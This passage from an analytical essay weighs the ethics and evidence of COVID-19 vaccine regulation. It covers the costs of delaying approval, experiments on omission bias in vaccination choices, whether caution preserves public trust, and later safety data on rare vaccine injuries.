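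However, it is not always harder to show that delay caused a particular death than that a vaccine caused a particular illness. Guillain-Barré syndrome was 3.3 times as common soon after RSV vaccination in England, so the chance that the vaccine caused any one of those early cases was about 70 percent (2.3 ÷ 3.3). If a vaccine prevents 95 percent of deaths, a person who died of COVID-19 while a dose for them was in storage would have had about a 95 percent chance of surviving with it. We hear less about such deaths partly because health agencies collect reports of illness after vaccination, but nobody files a report when a patient dies while an application is under review.

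Fear of blame may push regulators toward delay. In a 2021 essay quoted on Econlib, the doctor and blogger Scott Alexander argues that FDA officials expect outrage if they let a bad drug through and none if they hold up a good one. *The needs of the many* asked about 1,000 adults to judge a decision that protected a minority from fatal allergic reactions to a vaccine but led to more deaths overall. About 70 percent would not have punished the person who made it. That fits Alexander's account, but the survey did not test whether people would have punished the opposite decision more.

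Regulators can also face pressure to hurry. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies with mixed findings. One found that the FDA worked faster when a disease got more media coverage and its patient groups were richer. In 2021 the agency approved a drug for Alzheimer's disease against the recommendation of its own advisers. Patients with Alzheimer's know they are waiting for a drug and can organize, while people who will catch a virus next month don't yet know they will. Ten of the 15 studies measured the speed of review, which cannot show whether the FDA more often approves drugs too soon or too late.

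### Chappell's argument

Chappell argues that governments wrongly treated delay as the safe choice during the pandemic. The argument runs as follows:

1. A death from a disease that a vaccine would have prevented counts as much as a death from the vaccine.
2. In a pandemic, many people are in more danger without a promising vaccine than with it.
3. A government that forbids a willing person to take the vaccine is acting, not merely abstaining, and is responsible for the deaths it could foresee.
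4. A ban therefore needs its own cost-benefit case. If the government cannot show that the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit, it should allow access.

Someone strongly averse to risk can accept the first premise. Even if they give extra weight to the worst outcomes, they still have to count death from COVID-19 among them.

The second premise limits the argument. Chappell accepts that strict testing may be reasonable when people are fairly safe without the product. Even in a pandemic, the premise isn't true of everyone. In Lewis and Bonsall's model, taking an untested vaccine in the summer of 2020 made sense for a very old person with high exposure but not for a typical 20-year-old. By December, the trial results had made the premise plausible for most adults.

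In support of the third premise, Chappell imagines Sophie, who wants a vaccine, cannot get it because her government blocks access, and dies of COVID-19. The government stopped her from protecting herself, though it did not infect her. *The FDA kills far more people than vaccines do*, Chappell's reply to a 2025 FDA memo, compares this to keeping someone from food or water. If the comparison holds, people who think killing is worse than letting die should find a ban harder to justify than people who see no difference.

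The comparison works well if a company wants to sell the vaccine and Sophie wants to buy it. It works less well for the actual rollout because governments distributed the doses themselves, so part of what Sophie lacked was the government's help, and failing to help is closer to letting someone die.

Chappell cites a rough estimate by the economist Tyler Cowen that each day of delay in approval caused 2,000 American deaths. That is comparable to daily US deaths from COVID-19 that winter, so it is plausible only if a day's delay set back nearly everyone's vaccination by a day. Chappell notes that the figure should be lower if factories kept making doses during the review, because vaccinators could catch up.

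The first three premises support weighing the two risks equally, but Chappell's conclusion also favors access when it is unclear which risk is greater. That presumption depends on two other considerations, respect for people's choices and the value of what others learn from early recipients. A supporter of strict regulation can challenge both.

### What a ban might protect

Vaccines are given to healthy people, most of whom would never have died of the disease. Among 57-year-olds with a 10 percent chance of infection, it takes about 1,750 vaccinations to prevent one death, so nearly all of them take a risk without having their lives saved. Pugh and colleagues suggest that governments may have a duty not to permit a vaccine that does its recipients more harm than good. But nobody knows in advance which of the 1,750 the vaccine will save, and each has the same chance. A duty not to harm healthy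 people is therefore a reason to withhold a vaccine from those who should expect a net loss, but not from Sophie if she should expect a net gain.

A stronger reason for regulation is that the manufacturer runs the trials and profits if the results look good. Suppose half of all candidate vaccines work, and an honest analysis looks favorable for 80 percent of those that work and 20 percent of those that don't. A vaccine with a favorable result then has an 80 percent chance of working. If the company can run three independent analyses and publish the best, 49 percent of the vaccines that don't work will look good, and the chance that a vaccine with a favorable result works falls to 67 percent. A regulator that fixes the analysis in advance makes the same trial more informative for everyone. And if a company could sell its vaccine until someone else showed that it did more harm than good, it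 would have little reason to look for harm.

Most people also depend on the regulator because they cannot evaluate a trial themselves, so they may take permission as a sign that experts have found the vaccine safe. In a discussion under the blog post *Lessons from the Pandemic* (2021), Chappell proposes labeling such vaccines "UNTESTED, EXPERIMENTAL." This label would warn people without forbidding anything, but it would not help them choose among dozens of candidates, because the best and the worst would carry the same label.

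Early access can also keep researchers from collecting evidence, as it did when the vaccine trials lost their placebo groups. Adam Omelianchuk, who had chaired a research ethics board, cited hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma (blood plasma from people who have recovered) as further examples in the same discussion. The FDA authorized emergency use of both without proof from randomized trials, and Omelianchuk thought it then took too long to discover that neither had a significant benefit. Chappell replied that governments could at first offer access only through very large randomized trials.

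That is a major concession. People outside the trial still could not get the vaccine, and Sophie might join the trial, receive the placebo and die. A larger trial could reduce this problem by giving most participants the vaccine. The precision of a comparison depends on

1/(number vaccinated) + 1/(number on placebo)

If nine in ten participants get the vaccine instead of half, a trial needs about 2.8 times as many people to measure the difference in an illness that is about equally common in both groups with the same precision. Pfizer's trial would have grown from 43,548 people to about 121,000, while its placebo group would have shrunk from about 21,700 to 12,100. With 109,000 people vaccinated, the upper bound on the rate of an injury that didn't appear in the trial would have fallen from about 1 in 7,200 to 1 in 36,000. Five times as many people would have taken an unproven vaccine, which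 would have been worth the risk for many old people but not for most young adults. This version of Chappell's proposal is much easier to defend than open sale.

### The vaccination experiments

Chappell suspects that much of the resistance to such proposals comes from omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied this bias in 1990 using hypothetical vaccination decisions.

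In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) asked participants to suppose that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Participants stated the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants answered well below 9. Among these reluctant participants, the average was about 5, and some would accept no risk.

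An average of 5 implies that they counted a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as a death from flu, or w = 2 in the earlier formula. If the vaccine killed 6 in 10,000, a parent with that limit would refuse it and leave the child with an extra 4 in 10,000 chance of dying.

*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012), a reprint of the 1990 paper, describes another version in which the researchers said that the vaccine's deaths would fall on a "risk group," but that no test was available to identify its members. This missing information made people even more reluctant, although the overall risk was the same.

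Answers to such questions also predict behavior. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study in which adults who showed more omission bias in a hypothetical case were less likely to take a free flu vaccine. But people who distrust vaccines may not believe the risks they are told to assume, which would produce the same correlation.

*Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2003) argues that the methods of earlier studies made reluctance to vaccinate look more common than it was. Connolly and Reb asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, and a clear majority of each group said yes. Their choices depended more on which bad outcome they expected to regret, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

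Later work supports a modest effect with many exceptions:

- Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, found the bias again with methods meant to answer the criticisms, though some participants showed the opposite bias. They concluded that it depends largely on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly.
- Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a related experiment with 313 people. In one story, a tennis player either recommends a salad dressing to which his opponent is allergic or silently lets him order it. Participants judged harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions.
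- Jiménez, Mesoudi and colleagues (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, asked 202 women to imagine a child with symptoms caused by either a vaccine or a disease. The cause made no difference to how severe the symptoms seemed or how well the women remembered them. This experiment did not ask anyone to choose.
- *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Some tests suggested that studies without an effect had gone unpublished.

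An effect of 0.45 is moderate. If one randomly chosen person judges a harmful action and another judges the matching omission, the first will judge more harshly about 62 percent of the time. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame. The experiments therefore support the claim that most parents would refuse a beneficial vaccine less strongly than the claim that people blame officials more for harmful actions than for harmful omissions.

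### An error or a moral view

Baron and Ritov say that people are biased when they judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm allowed by not acting, because this prevents them from achieving their own goals. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* objects that these people may hold a different moral view, and that psychologists cannot decide which view is better.

Whether it is a mistake to treat harm from acting as worse than harm from delay depends partly on who bears each risk. In the 1990 experiment, the same child faces both. A parent who refuses a vaccine risk of 6 in 10,000 and accepts a disease risk of 10 in 10,000 leaves the child in more danger, so this looks like an error unless the parent has some further reason, such as a religious objection. The choice is harder for a government because the people a vaccine kills are mostly not the people it saves. Many moral traditions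 hold that we may not kill one person to save two others, and someone can apply this principle to vaccination without misunderstanding the numbers.

Participants' reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when they learned that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu. That fact matters to someone making policy for all children, but it does not change the risk to one's own child, which suggests that participants confused the two decisions.

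Even if the moral view is right, it does not clearly favor a ban, because forbidding the vaccine is an act by the government, while taking it is an act by the recipient. The 2004 finding about direct causation may explain why many people see it differently, since a vaccine injures someone directly and a ban does so only through a virus. But unlike a recipient who agreed to the vaccine's risk, Sophie did not agree to the ban.

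### Permitting, recommending and requiring

Consent can justify access even when safety data are thin. Chappell argues that people can agree to unknown risks as long as nobody hides that they are unknown. The FDA's fact sheet, which called the vaccine investigational, largely met this condition.

There may still be limits on the risks people should be allowed to accept. Pugh and colleagues mention a proposal that the risks of medical research should not exceed those of a dangerous but useful job such as firefighting. Chappell and Singer (2020) similarly argue in *Pandemic ethics* that if society may expose health workers to some level of risk to reduce the total harm from the virus, it may let informed volunteers take a comparable risk in promising research. Neither standard helps much when nobody can estimate the risk. Young children cannot consent, which is a reason to require a clearer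 benefit to the child.

Recommending a vaccine needs more justification than permitting it because a recommendation implies that the vaccine is probably good for people, and many will rely on that. Recommending it also creates obligations to people the vaccine injures. After Pandemrix, the ethicist Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist argued that the government should "take full responsibility" for people harmed by measures it had recommended, according to *A Dialogue about Vaccine Side Effects*.

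A vaccine mandate imposes the unknown risk on people who would otherwise refuse the vaccine. As Manski points out, the effect of a mandate is the difference between vaccinating everyone and vaccinating only those who would choose it. The benefit to willing recipients therefore does not count in the mandate's favor. Some people who refuse will have good reasons, such as a past allergic reaction.

The usual argument for a mandate is that vaccination protects other people. The next table applies this argument to adults in their early twenties with a 10 percent chance of infection. It assumes that the vaccine prevents 95 percent of deaths and 90 percent of transmission, and that an infected young adult has a 5 percent chance of infecting someone over 80, or 50 percent if the young adult works in a nursing home. The inputs other than the fatality rates are illustrative.

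| Who benefits | Deaths prevented per million young adults vaccinated |
|---|---|
| The young adults themselves | 29 |
| People over 80 who are unvaccinated | 370 |
| People over 80 who are vaccinated | 19 |
| Vaccinated nursing home residents, if the young adults work there | 190 |

All the benefits to others depend on the vaccine reducing transmission, which the trials had not established by December 2020. If it did not, the last three figures would be zero. Pfizer's trial also could not rule out an unseen injury affecting up to about 139 recipients per million. If such an injury were as bad as death, it could far outweigh the young adults' own benefit. Someone who thought such an injury unlikely could still reasonably choose the vaccine, but a government that wanted to require vaccination needed stronger evidence that such injuries were rarer or that the vaccine protected others.

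The table also shows a difficulty for general mandates. Vaccinating young adults protects others most while old people are unvaccinated, but at that stage scarce doses should usually go to old people. Once old people are vaccinated, the benefit they get from vaccinating young adults falls by 95 percent.

The case for requiring vaccination is stronger for people who work in nursing homes, because they meet many vulnerable people and, as Pugh and colleagues suggest, may have a professional duty to accept some risk for those in their care. That duty has limits, which is another reason to establish an upper limit on the vaccine's possible harm before requiring it. Even Chappell, who says that nobody should be forced to take an experimental vaccine, regretted in the 2021 post that governments had not required proof of immunity from elder-care workers. Under such a rule, workers could refuse the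 vaccine but might lose their jobs. Employers could give them a freer choice by offering them work away from residents until more safety data arrived.

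## Public trust as a reason for caution

Officials had another argument for caution, which holds even if harm caused by acting is no worse than harm allowed by delay. If they released a vaccine too soon and it failed, people might refuse other vaccines, and more could die than a faster rollout would have saved. Krause and Gruber wrote in October 2020 that confidence in "vaccines in general" was at stake, and that shortening the two-month follow-up could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorization. That autumn Peter Marks called vaccine confidence "the ultimate goal," as Robeznieks reported in *How the FDA plans to build physician trust for COVID-19 vaccine*. Marks said that for life to return to normal, 70 to 80 percent of people would have to take a vaccine that was 70 to 80 percent effective.

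The argument is a claim about total deaths, so evidence can count for or against it. It has four premises:

1. People avoid a vaccine that they think regulators rushed, and a longer wait would reassure them.
2. If a serious harm came to light after release, people would lose trust in other vaccines too.
3. A longer wait would prevent much of that loss, either by revealing the harm before release or by showing that regulators had been careful.
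4. The deaths avoided in this way would outnumber the deaths caused by waiting.

### The advisers' concerns in October 2020

The FDA's outside advisers met on October 22, 2020, before any company had applied for authorization of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Update from the Vaccines and Related Biologics Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC) Meeting* (Fink, 2020) reports that they expected the speed of development and the limits of the data to keep driving vaccine hesitancy, and feared that problems with a COVID-19 vaccine could hurt confidence in vaccines generally. Some thought two months of follow-up was too short for widespread use, especially with a new technology. Others were satisfied with two months because they thought surveillance during use was the best way to find rare harms. The FDA's *Summary Minutes 161st Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2020) record that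 many members wanted a longer period and none recommended a shorter one.

ECRI, an outside nonprofit that reviews medical technology for hospitals, made the same case. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, asked for six months of follow-up and warned that a weak vaccine could "poison the well for epidemic control for many years," as Neergaard and Perrone (2020) reported in *U.S. regulators, experts take up thorny vaccine study issues*. The committee's consumer representative, Sheldon Toubman, told the New York Times that "public trust equals success," according to HealthDay (2020).

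The political setting made the argument more persuasive. The White House had objected to the two-month rule a few weeks before a presidential election, and an Associated Press poll found that only 46 percent of Americans wanted a COVID-19 vaccine. Keeping to a standard it had already published let the FDA show that its scientists were making the decision. But neither Fink's slides nor the minutes contain an estimate of how many people would die during a longer follow-up, so they cannot show that more caution would have saved lives.

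### Whether a longer trial would have reassured people

KFF, an American health policy research organization, surveyed the public repeatedly during the rollout. In early December, KFF (2020) found that 71 percent of adults would definitely or probably get a free vaccine that scientists had judged safe, up from 63 percent in September. The share who were confident that a vaccine would be properly tested rose from 55 to 70 percent. 64 percent thought the pace of development was about right, while 22 percent thought it was too fast and 12 percent too slow.

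Confidence therefore rose sharply even though vaccine development did not slow. Between the two surveys, the election took place and the companies announced good trial results. The FDA's insistence on two months of data may also have helped, but the surveys cannot separate these causes. The results do suggest that much of the worry about haste concerned politics and missing evidence, which a regulator can address without adding months to a trial.

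The vaccine's newness still bothered many people. Among the 27 percent who said they would probably or definitely refuse it, 59 percent cited side effects as a major reason, 55 percent cited distrust of the government, 53 percent cited the vaccine's newness, and 51 percent cited the role of politics.

How much reassurance would a delay have to provide? Suppose that a share u of the population will take the vaccine, that the danger from the virus will last T months, and that regulators delay everyone's vaccination by w months. The delay increases the total time people spend protected only if it raises the share vaccinated by more than

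x = u × w ÷ (T − w)

If u is 60 percent and the danger lasts a year, a one-week delay has to raise uptake by about 1.2 percentage points. An extra four months, the difference between the FDA's rule and Schabacker's, would have to raise it by 30 points. The formula treats everyone's risk as equal and constant, and leaves out effects on other vaccines. Still, it suggests that a public meeting or a careful review might raise trust enough to justify the delay it causes, while a delay of several months would need a very large effect on public opinion.

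### People who planned to wait and see

In December, 39 percent of adults told KFF that they would wait to see how the vaccine worked for others, more than the 34 percent who wanted it as soon as possible. Those waiting were the obvious people for a longer trial to persuade. It would have had to persuade about three-quarters of them to raise uptake by 30 points.

| Share of US adults | December 2020 | January 2021 | May 2021 |
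|---|---|---|---|
| Already vaccinated | – | 6% | 62% |
| Wait and see | 39% | 31% | 12% |
| Only if required | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| Definitely not | 15% | 13% | 13% |

The group shrank quickly once vaccination began, a decline KFF (2021) had already found by January. According to KFF's profile that month, 29 percent of the group's members were under 30 and only 15 percent were 65 or older. A short wait added little risk for most of the young members. But nearly 5 percent of all American adults were both planning to wait and old enough to be in serious danger from COVID-19.

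When KFF let people answer in their own words, 55 percent of the group named side effects as their biggest concern. Six in ten did not yet know anyone who had been vaccinated. About half said they would be more likely to take the vaccine if they heard that millions of people had already taken it safely, but 60 percent said that news of a few serious allergic reactions would make them less likely to take it.

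Six months later, KFF (2021) reinterviewed people it had spoken to in January. Of those who had planned to wait and see, 54 percent had received at least one dose, compared with 92 percent of those who had wanted the vaccine as soon as possible and 24 percent of the more reluctant groups. So about half of the wait-and-see group had really intended to wait rather than refuse. Many of the rest still wanted more time, although tens of millions of people had taken the vaccines by then.

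KFF also asked everyone who had overcome their reluctance what had persuaded them. A quarter mentioned seeing other people, especially friends and relatives, get vaccinated without side effects. Seventeen percent said a family member had talked them into it, and 10 percent credited their doctor.

These answers weaken the premise that a longer trial would have reassured the public. The people who were waiting wanted to see the vaccine in ordinary use, which was impossible until regulators allowed it. Marks had similarly predicted in the autumn that "success will breed success" in communities that adopted the vaccine early.

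### Dislike of unknown odds

Some reluctance may come from ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever color wins, although they have no reason to think either color is rarer in the second.

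A new vaccine and a new virus both resemble the second urn. Courbage and Peter (2021), as quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, worked out that uncertainty about a vaccine's side effects or efficacy always makes an ambiguity-averse person less willing to take it. Uncertainty about the chance of falling ill, or of falling seriously ill, can make that person more or less willing. If a vaccine removes most of the risk of disease, whatever that risk turns out to be, it also removes most of the uncertainty about it, so ambiguity aversion should speed up vaccination.

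Pfizer's trial could not rule out an unseen early injury in up to 139 recipients per million. The infection fatality rate for 57-year-olds could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 3.64 percent. If they had a 10 percent chance of infection and the vaccine was 95 percent effective against death, it would prevent between 95 and 3,458 deaths per million people.

Someone who assumes the worst about both the vaccine and the virus compares 139 with 3,458 and gets vaccinated at once, even if every injury is as bad as death. If they instead assume the best about the virus, they compare 139 with 95 and wait. Omission bias might explain the decision to wait, as might a belief that the news exaggerates the danger of the virus, which 34 percent of the wait-and-see group held. A dislike of unknown odds does not explain it, because the person applies that dislike only to the vaccine.

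The theory is also a poor guide to what people did. Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than white adults to be in the wait-and-see group, and those in it worried more than its white members about both the virus and the vaccine. Distrust of the health care system could produce the same pattern, and KFF did not measure ambiguity aversion directly.

### Telling people what is unknown

If unknown odds put people off, officials might be tempted not to mention them. Petersen and colleagues (2021) gave some participants a description of a hypothetical vaccine that plainly stated its drawbacks, for example that it was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine. Others read vague assurances that it was "sufficiently effective" or had "acceptable" side effects. According to *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, the plain drawbacks reduced willingness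 to take the vaccine barely more than the vague assurances did.

Disclosing a drawback is different from admitting uncertainty about its size, which Stedtnitz and colleagues tested themselves. On December 22, 2020, they surveyed 2,165 British residents about a hypothetical vaccine. One set of participants read about its safety and another about its effectiveness, in one of three versions with about 270 people each:

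- **A single figure.** Serious side effects affect 2 people in 10,000, or the vaccine is 90 percent effective.
- **A range.** The same figure, followed by a range of 1 to 6 in 10,000, or 83 to 97 percent.
- **A range with reasons.** The same again, with an explanation of why nobody could be exact, such as that researchers had followed the volunteers for only a few weeks.

Another 538 people read no figures. Most participants later read an update in which the vaccine's results were at the worst end of the range, with side effects in 6 people in 10,000 or effectiveness of 83 percent. The table shows how much more willing people were to get vaccinated, on a scale from 0 to 6, if they had seen a range instead of a single figure. Asterisks mark differences that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time.

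| | Safety, range | Safety, range with reasons | Effectiveness, range | Effectiveness, range with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bad news | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| After the bad news | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.28* | +0.21* |
| Change between the two | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.12* | +0.20* |

Admitting uncertainty did not detectably reduce willingness. For the safety range, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.39, so any loss was probably tiny. The version with reasons made the vaccine seem slightly less safe, by 0.15 points, but that result was borderline statistically significant.

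The later benefit was small, and clear only for effectiveness. Among people who had seen a single figure, 11 percent found the update on effectiveness about as they had expected, compared with 30 percent of those who had seen a range. For safety, the shares were 36 and 46 percent. Since the trust argument is mainly about safety, the experiment only weakly supports the idea that candor protects trust in a vaccine when a harm turns out to be more common than expected.

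Mentioning serious side effects at all had a much larger effect than giving a range. People who read any of the three safety versions were 0.5 to 0.7 points less willing to get vaccinated than people who read no figures. Officials who want the highest immediate uptake therefore have a motive not to mention serious side effects, but that motive disappears if people will hear about them anyway.

The participants were better educated and more willing to be vaccinated than most people, and they read the bad news minutes after the first estimate. The updated estimate also stayed within the original range. Nobody had published a range for cerebral clots with low platelets, because they had not been listed as a possible harm. Officials can warn about such surprises only by saying that unlisted harms are possible, and this experiment did not test that kind of warning.

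Poor communication may itself reduce public trust. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent said what scientists and politicians told them had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, 91 percent blamed incomprehensible messages and 61 percent felt key information was missing. People who already distrust a vaccine may give such reasons after the fact, so the survey cannot show that clearer messages would have kept their trust.

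Publishing the evidence may not be enough either. Lin and Tung (2026), in *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update*, gave 1,066 people in Taiwan reports on COVID-19 vaccines, only some of which they had asked for. Participants changed their beliefs more after reading a report they had chosen, and they tended to choose reports on vaccines they already thought effective.

### Whether trouble with one vaccine spreads to others

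Lin and Tung also found that participants revised their beliefs about vaccines they had not read about, but less than their beliefs about the vaccines in the reports. Trust in one vaccine therefore affects trust in others, at least a little. But the reports gave published performance figures, and news of deaths might have a larger effect on trust in other vaccines.

The pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations in April 2021 offers a more realistic test. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* reports two large internet surveys of American adults that covered the weeks before, during and after the pause. About two-thirds of respondents knew of it. Unvaccinated people's reactions depended partly on how much they trusted the health authorities. Those whom the pause made less willing to be vaccinated were less inclined to take any of the vaccines, not just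 Johnson & Johnson's, as officials had feared.

Even so, the pause probably did little to reduce vaccination overall. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant was already rising before the pause, kept rising during it and leveled off afterward. Some of that rise would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, because willing people left the unvaccinated group as they got vaccinated. If 40 of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant and 40 of the other 60 get vaccinated, the hesitant share rises from 40 to 67 percent.

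KFF (2021) found that the share of adults who had received at least one dose rose from 56 to 62 percent between April and May, while the wait-and-see group shrank from 15 to 12 percent. The share who would definitely refuse hardly changed. Vaccination might have risen faster without the pause, and there is no comparison group to check this against, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse of trust.

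Even a large loss of confidence can be brief. *Association of Vaccine Confidence and Hesitancy in Three Phases of COVID-19 Vaccine* found that hesitancy in Japan rose from 17.5 percent in January 2021, before approval, to 65.3 percent in June, as vaccination of older people began, then fell to 19.4 percent in September. A poll taken only in June would have missed the recovery. But the recovery came during an epidemic, when people had a strong reason to reconsider, and trust in a routine childhood vaccine might return more slowly.

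The same events count against the premise that waiting would have prevented such losses of trust. The blood clots that followed AstraZeneca's vaccine were far too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect. They usually began within weeks of vaccination, so watching the same volunteers for four more months would not have revealed them and would only have delayed the scare.

### Said's calculation

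Chris Said's blog post *The FDA is 5X too worried about long term credibility* (2021) tried to quantify the argument. It appeared in July, when half of Americans had been vaccinated under emergency authorization and the FDA was still considering full approval. Said compared approving the vaccine immediately ("fast") with approving it a year later ("slow").

The calculation assumes a population of 300 million that needs a new COVID-19 vaccine every year for ten years. Fast approval raises vaccination in the first year from 50 to 65 percent, because it allows advertising, makes mandates easier and reassures some people. That adds 45 million person-years of vaccination. If a safety problem then emerges, vaccination falls in later years under both policies, but slightly more if the FDA had fully approved the vaccine.

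| What happens after approval | Probability | Net effect of fast approval over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No significant new safety problem | 85% | +45 million person-years |
| A moderate problem | 14% | +3 million |
| A major problem | 1% | −20 million |

The expected gain is

0.85 × 45 + 0.14 × 3 − 0.01 × 20 = 38 million person-years

Said assumes that 0.2 percent of unvaccinated people die each year for lack of the vaccine, and so arrives at about 80,000 lives.

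The result depends almost entirely on how much extra trust the FDA would lose by having approved the vaccine. In the moderate scenario, the extra loss is 42 million person-years over nine years, or about 1.6 percentage points of the population each year. With a loss that small, delay is almost never the better choice. Said writes that delay would make sense only if the long-term risks were five times as high, but the stated inputs give a threshold of about seven times. At that threshold, the two harmful scenarios would have a combined probability of 103 percent, so even someone certain of a safety problem would favor fast approval, assuming the same ratio of moderate to major problems.

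If the extra loss were about 11 points a year in both harmful scenarios, the two policies would do equally well. Said expects a much smaller extra loss because people frightened by a new harm would not care much whether the vaccine had been approved or only authorized. That reasoning is sensible, but no data support either figure.

Other assumptions are also open to question:

- The 15-point rise in vaccination is large. In a poll that Said cites, 30 percent of unvaccinated people said that full approval would make them more likely to get vaccinated. That is 15 percent of the population, so a rise of 15 points from reassurance alone would require every one of them to follow through. Mandates might make up the difference, but through compulsion more than trust.
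- A 0.2 percent yearly risk of death is about right for a 57-year-old with a one-in-three chance of infection. People who were still unvaccinated in mid-2021 tended to be younger, so 80,000 lives is probably too many. This changes the size of the gain but not which policy wins.
- Said holds that side effects of vaccines have always emerged well within a year. Dengvaxia is a counterexample, since its excess of hospital admissions appeared in the third year.
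- The calculation counts only COVID-19 vaccinations. Officials were worried about all vaccines, and a small drop in measles vaccination that lasted for decades could matter a great deal.

Said points out that two assumptions favor delay. One is that people will need vaccines every year, which makes future trust more valuable. The other is that the FDA is slow only once.

The FDA approved Pfizer's vaccine the following month, so the year's delay never happened. The calculation is also of little use for judging the first authorization, in December 2020. If the FDA had refused it, almost nobody would have taken the vaccine, so a hidden harm would have injured few people and done little damage to trust. Refusing would also have done far more harm than the later delay, because nobody was yet protected.

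### Where trust is a good reason and where it is an excuse

The trust argument was strongest against releasing a vaccine before phase 3, as Russia did in August 2020. In the review that Lewis and Bonsall cite, about 15 percent of vaccine candidates that reached phase 3 were never approved, so waiting for those results had a fair chance of preventing a public failure. Extending follow-up from two to six months had a much smaller chance of doing so and would have led to many more deaths, because an effective vaccine was ready by then.

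Public trust is also a reason to set a standard in advance and keep it under political pressure, hold public meetings, and publish uncertainty ranges along with best estimates. These measures take days or weeks, and they give people a reason to believe the regulator's verdict. To justify a longer delay, a regulator needs to estimate how many more people will accept the vaccine because of it. A regulator that cites trust without such an estimate may be protecting its own reputation, which suffers more from a visible vaccine injury than from the death of someone still waiting for a dose.

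People can also appeal to public trust to excuse haste. Some wanted full approval partly because it would persuade the hesitant, but approval persuades people only if they think it depends on the evidence. Suppose that nine in ten vaccines submitted are good enough, and that a regulator approves all of those and one in ten of the rest. An approved vaccine then has about a 99 percent chance of being good enough. If the regulator approves everything to encourage vaccination, that chance falls to 90 percent, the same as for any submitted vaccine, so people learn nothing from the approval.

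## What later data showed, and how to judge the early decisions

By late 2026, people had received billions of doses of the mRNA vaccines, and the first trial volunteers had gotten their injections more than six years earlier. Many questions that were open in December 2020 now have answers.

| Open question in December 2020 | What later data showed |
|---|---|
| How long would protection last? | It faded within months against infection, and more slowly against severe disease |
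| Would the vaccines reduce transmission? | They did at first, but much less once the Omicron variant arrived |
| Could vaccination make a later infection worse? | Researchers have found no sign of this |
| Were there injuries too rare for the trials to detect? | Yes: clots after the adenovirus vaccines and myocarditis after the mRNA vaccines |
| Were there injuries that began after months or years? | Nobody has found a common one, but a rare one is hard to rule out |

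*Safety and efficacy of mRNA vaccines*, a 2026 Lancet review by Blakney, Top and colleagues, covers laboratory research, clinical trials and population studies, and concludes that the vaccines are safe and effective. Geddes (2026) reports in *mRNA vaccines safe and effective, confirms Lancet review* that serious adverse events were rare and that the protection against severe disease substantially outweighed them. The evidence now includes children, pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems, whom the first trials mostly left out. But the review's reliability depends on the studies in it, and most of the later ones compare people who chose vaccination with people who did not.

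Another dose also adds less benefit than it once did. *Updated Evidence for Covid-19, RSV, and Influenza Vaccines for 2025-2026*, a review of 511 studies, found that mRNA vaccines against a later variant, XBB.1.5, were 46 percent effective against hospitalization. This figure is not comparable with the 95 percent reported in 2020, because most people in the later studies, whether or not they got the XBB.1.5 vaccine, already had some immunity from infection or earlier doses. The later studies therefore measured only the protection added by one more dose.

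### Rare injuries in 99 million people

The largest multi-country safety study is *COVID-19 vaccines and adverse events of special interest* (Faksova and colleagues, 2024). It used health records on 99 million vaccinated people in eight countries. The researchers chose 13 conditions in advance, counted new cases within 42 days of each dose, and compared the counts with those expected from pre-pandemic rates.

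After a first dose of AstraZeneca's vaccine, 190 people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, compared with 76 expected, and 69 had cerebral venous clots, compared with 21 expected. Myocarditis was up to six times as common as expected after an mRNA vaccine. Regulators had already recognized all three problems in 2021. A less familiar result was seven cases of a brain and spinal cord inflammation after Moderna's vaccine, compared with about two expected. Chance alone would produce seven or more cases about 1 time in 220, but the researchers made dozens of comparisons, so this is weak evidence that the vaccine caused the inflammation.

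These results support the FDA's 2020 argument that vaccine injuries usually begin within six weeks, because the clots and most of the myocarditis cases did. But a study with a 42-day window cannot test that argument, because it leaves out injuries that begin later. Such a window would have missed about half of the narcolepsy cases after Pandemrix, and narcolepsy was not among the 13 conditions studied.

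### Deaths over several years

Randomized trials offer the fairest comparison of death rates, but the vaccine trials were too small and short to be decisive. In Pfizer's trial, 15 vaccinated participants and 14 on placebo died before investigators told participants which injection they had received. Those numbers are about as consistent with a vaccine that halves the overall death rate as with one that doubles it.

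Shoemaker and colleagues found no new safety problem in AstraZeneca's two-year trial. The vaccine does cause clots with low platelets, but they saw no cases, which shows that a trial of that size can easily miss such a rare injury. The trial also lost most of its placebo group, which weakened the comparison between vaccine and placebo.

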